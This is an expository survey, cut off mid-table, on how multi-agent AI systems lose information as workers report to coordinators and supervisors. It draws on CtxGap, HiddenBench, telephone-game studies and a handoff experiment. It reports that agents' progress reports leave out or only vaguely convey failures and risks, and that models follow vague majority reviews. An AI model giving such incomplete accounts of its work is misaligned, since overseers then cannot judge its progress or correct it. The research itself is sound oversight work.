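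The sample didn't include the same share of every category, so the researchers weighted the questions. If a checkpoint had 20 eligible failures and 10 became questions, each counted twice. They also removed 56 of the 4,855 questions, because readers either got no credit for them even with the full record or could answer them fully from the task description. The other 4,799 gave these scores:

| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
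|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The main result is that readers of all the reports scored 40.7 percentage points lower than readers of the full record, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37.3 to 43.8. The agents themselves scored 93.6 percent when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing facts, but a supervisor would have had to know what to ask.

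A coordinator that receives a single report from each worker may have less information than a reader of all four reports. The latest report's score of 23.9 percent probably understates how much a single report can convey, because that report responds mainly to the latest instruction. A structured summary of about 3,000 characters scored 45.2 percent on its own.

On questions about failures, readers of the reports scored 82 points below the agents' own answers, the largest gap of any category. The gap for risks was smaller, at 29 points, perhaps because the final instruction asked about them. Reports were incomplete even when the work was good. In 30 of the 37 tasks, the final code passed tests that the agent had not seen. At the last checkpoint of those 30 tasks, readers of the reports scored 57.1 percent, while readers of the record scored 91.9 percent.

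One of the missing facts concerned Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had found that its change could break some sites that define their own type of user account. A user who changed their password and then used another device could get a server error (HTTP 500) instead of being logged out. The agent's reports did not explain what would trigger the error. Readers of the reports failed to answer the question about it in all three attempts, while readers of the record succeeded in all three. The study does not show that this omission led to a bad decision, but a developer deciding whether to release the change would probably want to know.

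### Whether the missing facts matter

In another CtxGap task, the agent temporarily removed its own changes to compare test results, but the command crashed before any tests ran. The agent restored the changes and repeated the comparison successfully. Its reports gave the final result and reasonably left out the failed attempt.

The researchers therefore asked two models to label 200 questions by whether the answer would help a supervisor judge progress, assess risk or decide what to do next. Among the 125 scored questions that both models considered relevant, readers of the reports scored 55.3 percent and readers of the record scored 91.4 percent. The 36.1-point gap suggests that the reports omitted much more than trivia, but no person checked the models' relevance labels.

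In a further test, a model acting as supervisor wrote the agent's next instruction. Giving it a fact missing from the reports changed that instruction 18.9 percentage points more often than repeating a fact it already had. Only one of the seven instructions that the researchers checked by hand was explicitly aimed at the new fact, so the extra information may have changed the wording more than the decision. The study did not test human supervisors.

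The gap seems fairly robust to the choice of model. Xu and colleagues redid the whole measurement with DeepSeek, from extracting the facts to grading the answers, and got a gap of 39.8 points. When two people graded a sample of the answers, their grades gave nearly the same gap as the model judge's. On 12 tasks run in three harnesses, the gap ranged from 39.0 to 49.0 points.

The exact size of the gap depends on the choice of tasks and questions. The 37 tasks weren't chosen at random and included too few difficult ones. Across a larger set of 76 tasks, the gap was 43.8 points. The questions came from the record, so some asked for exact file names or commands that a good report might omit. But on 74 questions that two models agreed didn't depend on such details, the gap was still 36.9 points.

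### Mentioning a fact and conveying it

A report mentions a fact if it refers to that fact, and conveys it if a reader can use the report to answer a question about it. In the payments review, "I looked into some refund failures" mentions the problem, but a reader can't tell how serious it is. If the two failing tests were the only ones with a change of currency, "Both refunds after a currency change failed; 38 others passed; cause unknown" conveys the problem in twelve words.

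Two annotators checked 195 of the facts that contributed to CtxGap's gap. Both found that the largest group was facts the reports mentioned without enough detail. After weighting, these made up 55.4 percent of the gap according to one annotator and 59.2 percent according to the other. Facts the reports didn't mention at all made up 42.1 and 33.7 percent, respectively. Both confidence intervals for the largest group include 50 percent, so it may not be a majority.

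In one of these cases, the agent wrote two scripts to test how Django connects to a database. One recorded the settings Django passed on, and the other tried the connection with and without a password. The agent reported that it had tested with a fake version of the database program, but it didn't identify the scripts or explain what each did. A check only for a mention of the test would have counted the test as reported.

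The researchers then tried to repair 99 such reports in two ways. Adding another mention of the fact changed readers' scores by −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The readers already knew the event had occurred but lacked the condition, value or cause needed to answer the question. Adding a short piece of evidence from the record, such as a command and its output, produced scores 18.9 points higher than adding another mention did.

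Part of that gain came from giving readers the answer. The researchers could see the question and reference answer when they selected the evidence, and in 11 cases much of the evidence's wording overlapped with that answer. Without those cases, the gain fell to 13.8 points. An agent writing a report doesn't know the question in advance, so it can't choose evidence this well.

A worker also has to understand the evidence before it can explain it. Liu (2026) argues in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* that a note contains what its writer has worked out. A worker that hasn't connected the refund failures to the change of currency can't report the connection, although it could still include the two test results.

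Even a clear statement may not help if the next agent doesn't act on it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes handoffs that correctly recorded a step as completed, but the receiving agent repeated it anyway. Improving the report can't fix that kind of failure.

### What better reports can recover

Xu and colleagues also tested whether reports could convey more without becoming longer. At 129 checkpoints, a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about their original total length, which raised readers' scores from 67.2 to 75.5 percent. The starting score is higher than in the main study because this test used a selected set of checkpoints. When the model was told to focus on the kinds of facts that reports most often lost, readers scored 75.7 percent, no detectable improvement over an ordinary rewrite.

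The gain of about eight points shows that the original reports used their space inefficiently. An agent told to write better might not achieve the same result, because the model doing the rewriting could look back over the whole record, while the agent wrote its reports one stage at a time.

Adding a summary to the existing reports gave more varied results. The next table covers only facts that readers could not infer from the original reports. The targeted summaries focused on failures, facts, progress and the working environment, the categories that had lost the most information in a separate set of tasks.

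| Added to the existing reports | Median length of the addition in characters | Score on the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary progress summary | 1,573 | 3.1% |
| Short targeted summary | 1,461 | 11.0% |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 3,184 | 28.1% |
| Long targeted summary | 5,694 | 60.2% |

Asking for another summary recovered almost nothing, probably because the new summary repeated what the earlier reports had covered. Asking for particular kinds of facts helped, but the largest gain needed nearly four times as much text as an ordinary summary. That much text may be manageable from one worker, but a coordinator with five would have to read more than 28,000 extra characters and then fit whatever mattered into its own short report.

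## What is lost when a coordinator merges many reports

A coordinator condenses text, as a worker does, but it must also make decisions that a worker with a single record never faces. It chooses which workers' findings get space. When two reports conflict, it decides which to believe, or whether to pass the disagreement on. It also judges how much stronger a finding becomes when several workers report it.

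In the payments review, one worker might report that refunds work and another that two refunds failed. The coordinator could dismiss the failures as a fluke, report that refunds are broken, or notice that only one of the workers tested a change of currency. It can notice this only if both workers reported which currencies they tested.

### Weak signals that nobody reports

Suppose each of the 25 workers in the payments review runs into one fault that it can't explain. Past experience suggests that test systems produce an average of 0.2 such faults per worker. If faults occur independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a given worker sees at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. Each worker dismisses its fault because an event that likely is unremarkable, and leaves it out of its report.

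Together, however, the workers have seen 25 faults where they should have seen about 5. The chance of 25 or more is

P(X ≥ 25) = Σ e^(−5) 5^x / x!, summed over x = 25, 26, 27, …

which comes to about 1.6 × 10^(−10), or 1 in 6 billion. The payments system almost certainly has a problem, but none of the reports mentions it.

A coordinator with five workers could have seen part of the pattern. Its workers met 5 faults where 1 was expected, which happens by chance about once in 270 times. That is unusual enough to report, and a lead agent that added up five such counts would have the full evidence. As in the CEO problem, information is lost because details are cut before anyone compares them. Preventing this takes only a few tokens per report, such as "unexplained faults: 1". A coordinator can add up the counts only if it asks every worker for this number rather than for notable findings.

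The calculation assumes that faults are normally rare and that they occur independently. If the normal rate is one fault per worker, 25 faults among 25 workers are no surprise. If a single network outage hit every worker at once, the 25 reports describe one event, and a coordinator that treats them as separate faults overcounts.

### One source counted several times

Suppose three workers each report that the currency service handles refunds correctly, and such reports are right 80 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, one report raises the odds that the claim is true to 4 to 1. Three independent reports raise them to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), or about 98 percent. But if all three workers read the same page of the supplier's documentation, the odds are still 4 to 1, and the reports could be worded identically in either case.

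To divide out the shared evidence, as in the earlier example of the faulty machine, the coordinator must know which evidence the workers share. Chu and Shen note that the correct rule becomes more complex when the agents' information overlaps in arbitrary ways.

Language models tend to judge a fact by how many agents stated it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gave models notes from discussions among four agents, with a tag on each line listing the agents who had stated that fact. Some facts had been given to all four agents, so a fact with four names was no better supported than a fact with one, but the models still gave it more weight. In tasks where the widely held facts favored a wrong option, removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 14 percentage points on two small open models. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model, accuracy rose from 72.8 to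 97.2 percent. Shuffling the tags among the facts helped the two small models almost as much, even though the lines stayed in the same order.

Removing the names doesn't always help. It lowered one model's accuracy by 10.6 points when the widely held facts were the useful ones. And when workers have observed something separately, the number who report it is evidence. A coordinator therefore needs to know both how many workers reported a fact and where each of them got it.

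Claims can also gain support as agents repeat them. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents read one another's earlier answers over five rounds. The estimated reproduction number for false claims, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, was 1.08, just above the threshold of 1 at which they sustain themselves. A defense that included checking claims against outside sources lowered it to 0.81. Workers in a strict tree don't read one another's reports, but false claims could spread in a similar way if a coordinator sends its summary back down as background for the next task and the workers repeat it.

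Even separate observations may share a cause of error. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) point out that agents often share errors when their underlying models are identical or closely related. Agreement among such agents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people.

### Facts that only one agent has

Counting support also works against true findings that only one agent has made. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the classic experiment on this, called the hidden profile, in 1985. All members of a group receive some shared facts, and each also receives private facts that nobody else has. The shared facts favor a wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the private facts. Summarizing this research, Chu and Shen write that human groups spend more time on the shared facts and so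 miss decisions that depend on the private ones.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turned the experiment into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. One agent knows that the river has risen to just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out the town across the bridge only when combined. The other two agents know that a supply truck was heading for a tunnel and that a fire is blocking the truck, which rules out the town beyond the tunnel. That leaves a hill, which looks unattractive because everyone knows a mudslide has blocked its walking trails.

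Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when it had all the facts.

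Longer discussions and larger groups didn't solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than 1 in groups of seven, although the larger groups worked on different tasks.

To find out whether the agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks:

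| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarizes each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents follow a set form of exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, both models could nearly always use them. The extra agent, the nearest thing here to a coordinator, could repeat only what the others had said. The structured exchange is easy to copy in a hierarchy. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two facts that matter to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent states the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain.

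The problem persists in newer models. When Imel and colleagues ran the HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a text search found that agents had stated their private facts in full in only 1.7 percent of cases. A model that read the whole transcript chose correctly 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.9 percent when it had no notes and 89.7 percent when it had all the facts.

The setup exaggerates the problem somewhat. The instructions asked agents to keep their messages to one or two sentences, and a text search misses facts that agents paraphrased. Li and colleagues also chose most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 usually failed them with partial information. In a hierarchy, workers report without hearing from each other, so they can't adopt an early consensus. But a worker still can't tell which facts only it has.

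### Choosing which findings to keep

Even if all the facts reach the coordinator, it still has to decide which ones to keep. The hidden profile suggests favoring facts that few workers reported. Another rule is to favor facts that bear on the decision. Imel and colleagues tested both rules with 60 invented decisions, such as which company should supply a hospital's scanners. Each decision came with five facts that supported the best option, three true facts that favored a rival, and four that had nothing to do with the stated criteria. The researchers varied whether all four agents or only one knew each kind of fact, which gave eight versions of each decision. A model then decided from notes too short to hold everything.

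| What the notes kept | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| Facts at random | 64.5% | 63.4% |
| The rarest facts first | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| Relevant facts first | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| A written summary of the evidence | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Everything, with no length limit | 73.1% | 72.6% |

On average, keeping the rarest facts was no better than choosing at random. Accuracy was 90 to 97 percent when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared, and 18 to 40 percent when the misleading facts were private instead. A worker's unusual finding may be crucial, but it may also be a mistake or a distraction.

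Choosing facts by relevance helped on average but failed in the classic hidden profile, where it did 20 to 32 points worse than choosing by rarity. It failed there because misleading facts can be relevant. For example, one supplier had passed every electrical safety inspection but had taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Notes that kept the inspections and dropped the repair delays would be true and relevant but would still favor the wrong company. Even a filter that identified relevant facts perfectly had this problem.

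The best predictor of a correct decision was the balance of the facts that remained. When the notes favored the wrong option by two facts, the models were right 10 to 14 percent of the time. When the notes favored the right option by four or more, they were right 96 percent of the time. A coordinator should therefore compare the evidence for and against each option before it cuts anything, because ranking findings one at a time can change which option the remaining facts favor. The balance was a simple count in these tasks because every relevant fact counted equally, but in the payments review, one confirmed refund failure could outweigh twenty passed tests.

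### Merging in layers

Researchers faced a similar problem when summarizing books too long for a model's context window. The usual method, hierarchical merging, divides the text into chunks, summarizes each one and merges the summaries until one remains. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), and their summaries matched human quality for about 5 percent of books. Chang, Lo and colleagues, in *BooookScore* (2023), compared merging with a single running summary that a model updates chunk by chunk. Merging gave more coherent summaries, but the running summary kept more detail. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), Ou and Lapata warn that repeated merging can amplify false statements. Their Llama models did better when the merging step also included passages from the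 original text, which suggests that coordinators might benefit from access to the workers' records.

Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, offers a formula for how many findings survive a tree of agents. The model assumes that an agent that receives b findings keeps each one with probability C·b^(−δ). The constant C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, and δ measures how quickly that chance falls as findings crowd together. If N findings pass through k layers of merging, each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, and a finding has to survive k merges. The expected number that reach the top is

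Y = N · (C·b^(−δ))^k = C^k · N^(1−δ)

The crowding term depends only on the total number of findings, so spreading them over more agents doesn't reduce how many are lost. Each extra layer multiplies the result by C, which is at most 1.

From 600 logs of a research agent, He estimates that δ is 0.34 and C is 0.571. If each of the 25 workers in the payments review had one finding, a lead agent reading all 25 would pass on about 4.8 of them. With a layer of coordinators between the workers and the lead agent, it would pass on about 2.7.

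These figures are a weak guide to real coordinators. To estimate C, He looked at searches that returned a single result and counted how often the agent's next message mentioned that result. An agent that sensibly ignored a useless result therefore counts as having lost it. The formula also treats all findings alike, although a good coordinator keeps the important ones.

In this model, layers help by protecting the lead agent, whose context lasts for the whole task and keeps any error that enters it. If each item has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a lead agent that reads 25 items has a 28 percent chance of avoiding all errors, while one that reads five merged reports has a 77 percent chance. But this assumes that a merged report is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. If coordinators copy their workers' errors into their reports, the extra layer does not protect the lead agent.

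### Whether structure contains errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the second, the agents debated one another's answers without a coordinator. In the third, they dealt only with a coordinator, and in the fourth they also dealt directly with one another. Separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, debating agents 7.8 times, and agents that dealt only with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures measure the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, which the researchers estimated from logs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows why they can't be failure rates. If each member does one independent part of a task,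 a team of four can fail at most four times as often as a single agent, and the teams in the main comparison had no more than four members.

The effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Kim and colleagues found that, on average, single agents completed 46.6 percent of tasks, debating teams 47.7 percent, teams with only a coordinator 46.3 percent, and teams of separate agents 37.0 percent. Even the separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Adding a coordinator made up for the loss from dividing the work, but on average it brought no gain over a single agent, and debate did about as well. Results varied widely between tasks. Coordinated teams did 81 percent better than single agents at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50 percent worse at a planning task in which each step depended on the one before.

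The researchers also sorted the errors by type. Agents failed to use something they had already established in 24.1 percent of cases when they worked separately, 11.2 percent when they debated and 8.3 percent when they had a coordinator. For contradictions, the figures were 16.8, 11.5 and 9.1 percent. The coordinator also introduced errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, but only in 1.8 percent of cases. This is good evidence that comparing reports catches mistakes, though it doesn't show whether the final answer included everything important.

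Some failures happen before the coordinator merges any reports. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, sorts 14 ways multi-agent systems fail into three groups: poor task specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking. In an analysis by He of 1,642 labelled logs from seven systems, each group appeared in more than half of the logs, and three quarters had at least one failure. He also estimates that about one in sixteen sets of instructions sends an agent off target. At that rate, a coordinator with five workers has about a 27 percent chance of receiving at least one report that answers the wrong question, and such a report may look normal.

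More recent work suggests that the timing of when agents share their findings matters. Lattimer and colleagues, who propose a field called Agent Management Science, gave 23 very hard mathematics problems to agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35 percent of them, and a team of four solved 57 percent. A system that worked in phases, designed to keep the agents from settling on one line of reasoning too early, solved 78 percent. It also had a team check each promising answer. Its lead over the team of four was only five problems. In a separate test, ten agents worked either as one group or as several teams. The better arrangement varied by task and gained up to 13 points.

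### Coordinators as filters

A coordinator should leave some material out, because passing on everything would include every false alarm. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well eight models filter material from subordinates. In one test, an agent acting as a judge read the record of a real US Supreme Court case and both sides' arguments, one of which contained a false statement about the case's history. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9 percent) repeated the error. This is a very good result, even though the models may have remembered some of the cases.

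With ordinary instructions, only 9 percent of the rulings pointed out that the false statement was wrong. The rest left it out, gave the correct fact without comment or, occasionally, repeated the error. Listing the judge's duties in the prompt raised the share to 25 percent. A person who reads only the ruling usually doesn't learn that one of the sources was unreliable, so they can't consider that when deciding whether to trust that source's other claims.

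The models did much worse when they had to weigh opinions. In another test, an agent read a scientific paper and four reviews of it. Three vague reviews argued against the conference's decision, and one specific review argued for it. The agent's final decision followed the vague majority in 48 percent of cases, ranging from 20 percent with Claude Opus 5 to 71 percent with GLM-5.3. The same models disagreed with the conference 31 percent of the time when they saw only the paper, so the reviews account for the other 17 points. Removing the numerical scores barely changed the result. When the reviews were split two against two, the agents tended to side with the specific ones, so they could recognize a better argument but sometimes deferred to the majority anyway.

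A second layer of review hardly helped. Another agent received the first agent's recommendation, the paper and all the reviews, and reached the same decision in 933 of 944 cases. Instructions to decide independently and to overrule a simple vote count reduced how often decisions followed the majority from 48 to 28 percent.

The judge could check the false statement against a document it had been given, while the reviews required a judgment of quality. A coordinator in the payments review can make the same kind of check as the judge if it can open the worker's test log and see whether the refunds really failed or the worker set up the test wrongly. If it has only the reports, it may see four workers who had no trouble and one who did.

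## What repeated summarizing does

Three agents summarize a finding in turn before it reaches the overseer. Psychologists and economists studied how this changes information long before language models existed.

### Chains of people

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett used a written version of the children's game of telephone, which he called serial reproduction. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory. The next person read that version and did the same. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a chapter from a book first published in 1932, Bartlett explains that he wanted to see how different people's changes add up.

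Even short chains changed the stories drastically. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, the order of events changed, and some conclusions turned into their opposites. When eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, an owl became a recognizable cat. Participants could still be satisfied that they had left out only unimportant details.

In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall argue that later psychologists, and sometimes Bartlett himself, drew too strong a conclusion from this. His best-known text, a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts", was strange to his English participants, and he picked it partly because he expected it to change. He also admitted that the experiments encouraged people to shorten what they read. His theory predicts that material lasts much better if it fits what people already know. But when he gave a report of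 a cricket match to people who followed the sport, they made almost every possible error.

Asking for accuracy helps, but perhaps only for the first few retellings. In a later experiment, sixteen chains of five students retold "The War of the Ghosts" and a familiar urban legend. The experimenters told half the chains to write as if for a police officer and the other half as if for a friend. The first group kept about 25 percent of the details on average and the second about 20 percent, but the difference had disappeared by the fourth retelling.

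These people were working from memory, whereas a language model has the whole text in its context while rewriting it, so it should lose fewer names and numbers. But it still has to choose what to leave out, and the next model in the chain can't see what was omitted.

### Loss at each level of an organization

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used Bartlett's results to help explain why companies can't grow indefinitely. In his model, a subordinate carries out a fraction α of what a superior intends. Williamson assumed that α is the same at every level and that no level makes up for the losses of another. An organization with n levels has n − 1 handoffs between top and bottom, so the fraction that gets all the way through is

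α^(n − 1)

Five levels have four handoffs between them, so an α of 0.95 leaves 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, and an α of 0.8 leaves about 41 percent. When each manager supervises ten people, adding a level gives the company ten times as many workers but only 10α times as much useful output. The company also has to pay the extra managers, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

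Williamson's fraction describes orders passed down a hierarchy, but his argument also covers information passed up. In He's formula for AI agents, which has the same form, each extra layer multiplies the number of surviving findings by a constant.

Poor requests and poor answers can also make each other worse, because a manager with a distorted picture asks for the wrong information. Researchers later added this loop to Williamson's model and simulated 100 rounds of decisions. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently. That result depends on their assumption that answers get worse faster than requests do. When the two worsened in proportion, control rose and fell but never collapsed.

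A survey of real organizations suggests that a single α can't describe everything that passes between levels. In *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy*, Ouchi (1978) used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of managing people, measuring what they produce and watching how they work. The use of output measures passed through three levels with relatively little loss, but control of behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi attributes this inconsistency to differences in the work people do, which affect how closely a manager needs to watch them.

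Ouchi's results make it plausible that a count is passed up through more levels than an account of how someone did the work. In the payments review, "38 of 40 refund tests passed" could easily reach the top intact, but the fact that both failures followed a change of currency is much less likely to. Ouchi studied how managers exercise control, though, so the data can't show how much of a report's content is preserved. For example, a company can use sales targets at every level and still have false sales figures.

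### The foam strike on Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows that how one writer presents a fact can affect what the next writer does with it. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers tried to estimate the damage with a program called Crater, whose test data came from much smaller pieces. Their slides gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches and the test pieces' volume as 3, so the foam was 640 times as large.

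That comparison appeared near the bottom of a slide whose title suggested that the test data made the estimate cautious. A manager who attended the engineers' presentation then condensed it into an informal spoken briefing for the mission's managers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, the briefing left out the uncertainties and assumptions that signaled danger. The managers concluded that the strike did not threaten the shuttle's safety. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

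Williamson's formula assumes that a fact's chance of surviving one handoff doesn't depend on what happened at the last one. On the Columbia slide, the most important fact survived the first condensation, but in a place where the next reader could easily miss it. Counting the surviving facts would have shown no loss at that stage. Conversely, a finding that a worker puts in the first line of its report probably has a better chance of surviving each later handoff.

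Other things went wrong besides the briefing. Managers already tended to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem, and engineers who asked for pictures of the wing in orbit didn't get them. Managers might have reacted the same way to a fuller briefing.

### Telephone games with language models

In the simplest experiments with language models, one model rewrites a text, another rewrites the result, and so on. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 rewrites with six models and 20 starting texts. Each chain used one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language).

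They wanted to know whether different texts drift toward the same point, which they call an attractor. For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the value x at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

x_end = a + b · x_start

If b is between −1 and 1, feeding each chain's result into another chain brings x ever closer to the attractor, a/(1 − b). The strength of the attractor is 1 − b. For example, if a is 600 characters and b is 0.4, the attractor is at 1,000 characters. A text of 3,000 characters would shrink to 1,800 after one chain, 1,320 after two and 1,128 after three, while a text of 200 characters would grow toward 1,000.

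Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. The attractors were weakest when models had to keep the meaning and strongest when they continued the text. Summarizing probably falls in between, since the writer has to keep the meaning but can choose which parts.

A single rewrite also poorly predicted the result of a chain of rewrites. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first rewrites were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but by the ninth, Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. A builder who tests a coordinator on one handoff could therefore choose the wrong model for a system with many handoffs.

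None of these properties shows whether the text is still true. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by translating English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, mainly with two small models. One chain, through Thai, began with a story about a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the second round, the story was still nearly right. By the tenth, a bus had received a $50,000 fine because of a large rock. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The number 50,000 stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

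The researchers scored accuracy by splitting each text into small factual statements and asking a stronger model how many of them the original supported. Accuracy fell least in chains that went through French and most in those that went through Thai. When each round went through four languages, the score fell to 5.4 percent after 10 rounds and 4 percent after 100, so nearly all the loss happened in the first 10 rounds.

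Rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, both reduced the loss. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, probably because a model that always picks its most likely wording soon arrives at a text that it reproduces almost unchanged.

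*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tracked different kinds of information through chains of 100 steps. The place, the organization and the central figures of a story tended to last, while quotations and hedges vanished quickly. Dates, vote counts and people's names fell in between, with half-lives of 7 to 57 steps. Facts in this middle group survived in 25 to 50 percent of cases. The loss must have slowed a great deal for some of them, because a fact that kept disappearing with a half-life of 7 steps would almost certainly be gone after 100.

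Like the translation experiment, this suggests that the first few handoffs do the most harm. A hierarchy of agents has only a few handoffs, so they all happen before the harm levels off.

After the last step, the researchers asked a model to present the information to a human reader. This left the number of facts effectively unchanged (8.7 before, 8.8 after), as expected from the data processing inequality.

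Telephone games may also make models look more reliable than they are. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) points out that experimenters often tell models to pass a message on "as accurately as possible", which could hide what they would do if just asked to relay it. In a collection of 700 five-step chains made up of people, models or both, the meaning tended to survive well when a model refined a summary that a person had written. The mixed chains behaved differently depending on the order, so a person who edits a model's report may not have the same effect.

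### The handoff experiment

Liu's experiment from November 2026 is closer to real work than most telephone games are. Each agent had to discover something, write it down in a small space and leave the next agent to act on it. In most telephone games, each writer passes on a text of roughly the same length, and nobody in the chain needs to use it.

The agents played 56 small text games, or "worlds", with hidden rules. In each "life", an agent read a screen, typed actions and saw what happened, until it reached the goal, ran out of moves or broke a rule that ended the life. It could earn up to five marks, the fifth for reaching the goal. One world had two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps showed how to set the dials. One button started a timed operation and the other completed it, but only if the dials were right and the agent had made one further move first. An agent that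 took too long lost the life, and the screen explained none of this.

Each world came in 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, so passing on a list of moves was useless. Liu also had a note for each world that stated all its rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached the goal in 95.8 percent of lives with this note and in 0.6 percent without it. An agent that failed therefore nearly always lacked information that would have fit in a note.

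Liu compared six conditions. In four of them, agents played eight lives in a row:

| Condition | What the agent has when it plays | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | – |
| Relay | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and one life |
| Compaction relay | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and the records of all lives so far |
| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | – |
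| Memory | Its whole history, because one agent plays all eight lives | – |
| Oracle | The designer's note | – |

Every model did better with its full history than in a chain of agents that passed on notes. The scores below are averages out of five. For Relay and Memory, they cover only the last four lives, after agents had time to learn. The last column shows what share of the single agent's learning the chain failed to match.

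| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

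For four of the models, a chain of eight agents ended up about where a single agent had been after four lives. For the other two, the chain ended up about where a single agent had been after two and a half to three lives.

The loss depended on how hard a world was for the model. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds that the single agent solved within two lives. It lost 0.62 marks in worlds that the single agent solved in three or four lives, and 1.01 in worlds that the single agent took longer to solve or never solved. An agent that can work out a rule in one life only has to write it in the note. The weaker models lost little in some of the hardest worlds because, even with a full history, they learned little there to pass on.

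Human chains seem to have done better in the 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues on which Liu based the design. People played unfamiliar video games for two lives each and left a message for the next player. These chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the next player faced the same situation, so a message could describe a route. Liu has not yet tested people in the new worlds.

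### Where the loss comes from

Relay differs from Memory in three ways. The agent changes after every life, each note has to be short, and each writer sees only the last note and one new life. The other two conditions separate these effects, because the total loss is the sum of three differences:

Memory − Relay = (Memory − Record relay) + (Record relay − Compaction relay) + (Compaction relay − Relay)

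The first difference is the cost of changing agents. The next is the cost of compressing the records once, into 300 characters. The last is the cost of compressing repeatedly, so that each note builds on another note. Liu measured all three on the ten worlds where each of three models had lost the most:

| Model | Changing agents | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss in marks |
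|---|---|---|---|---|
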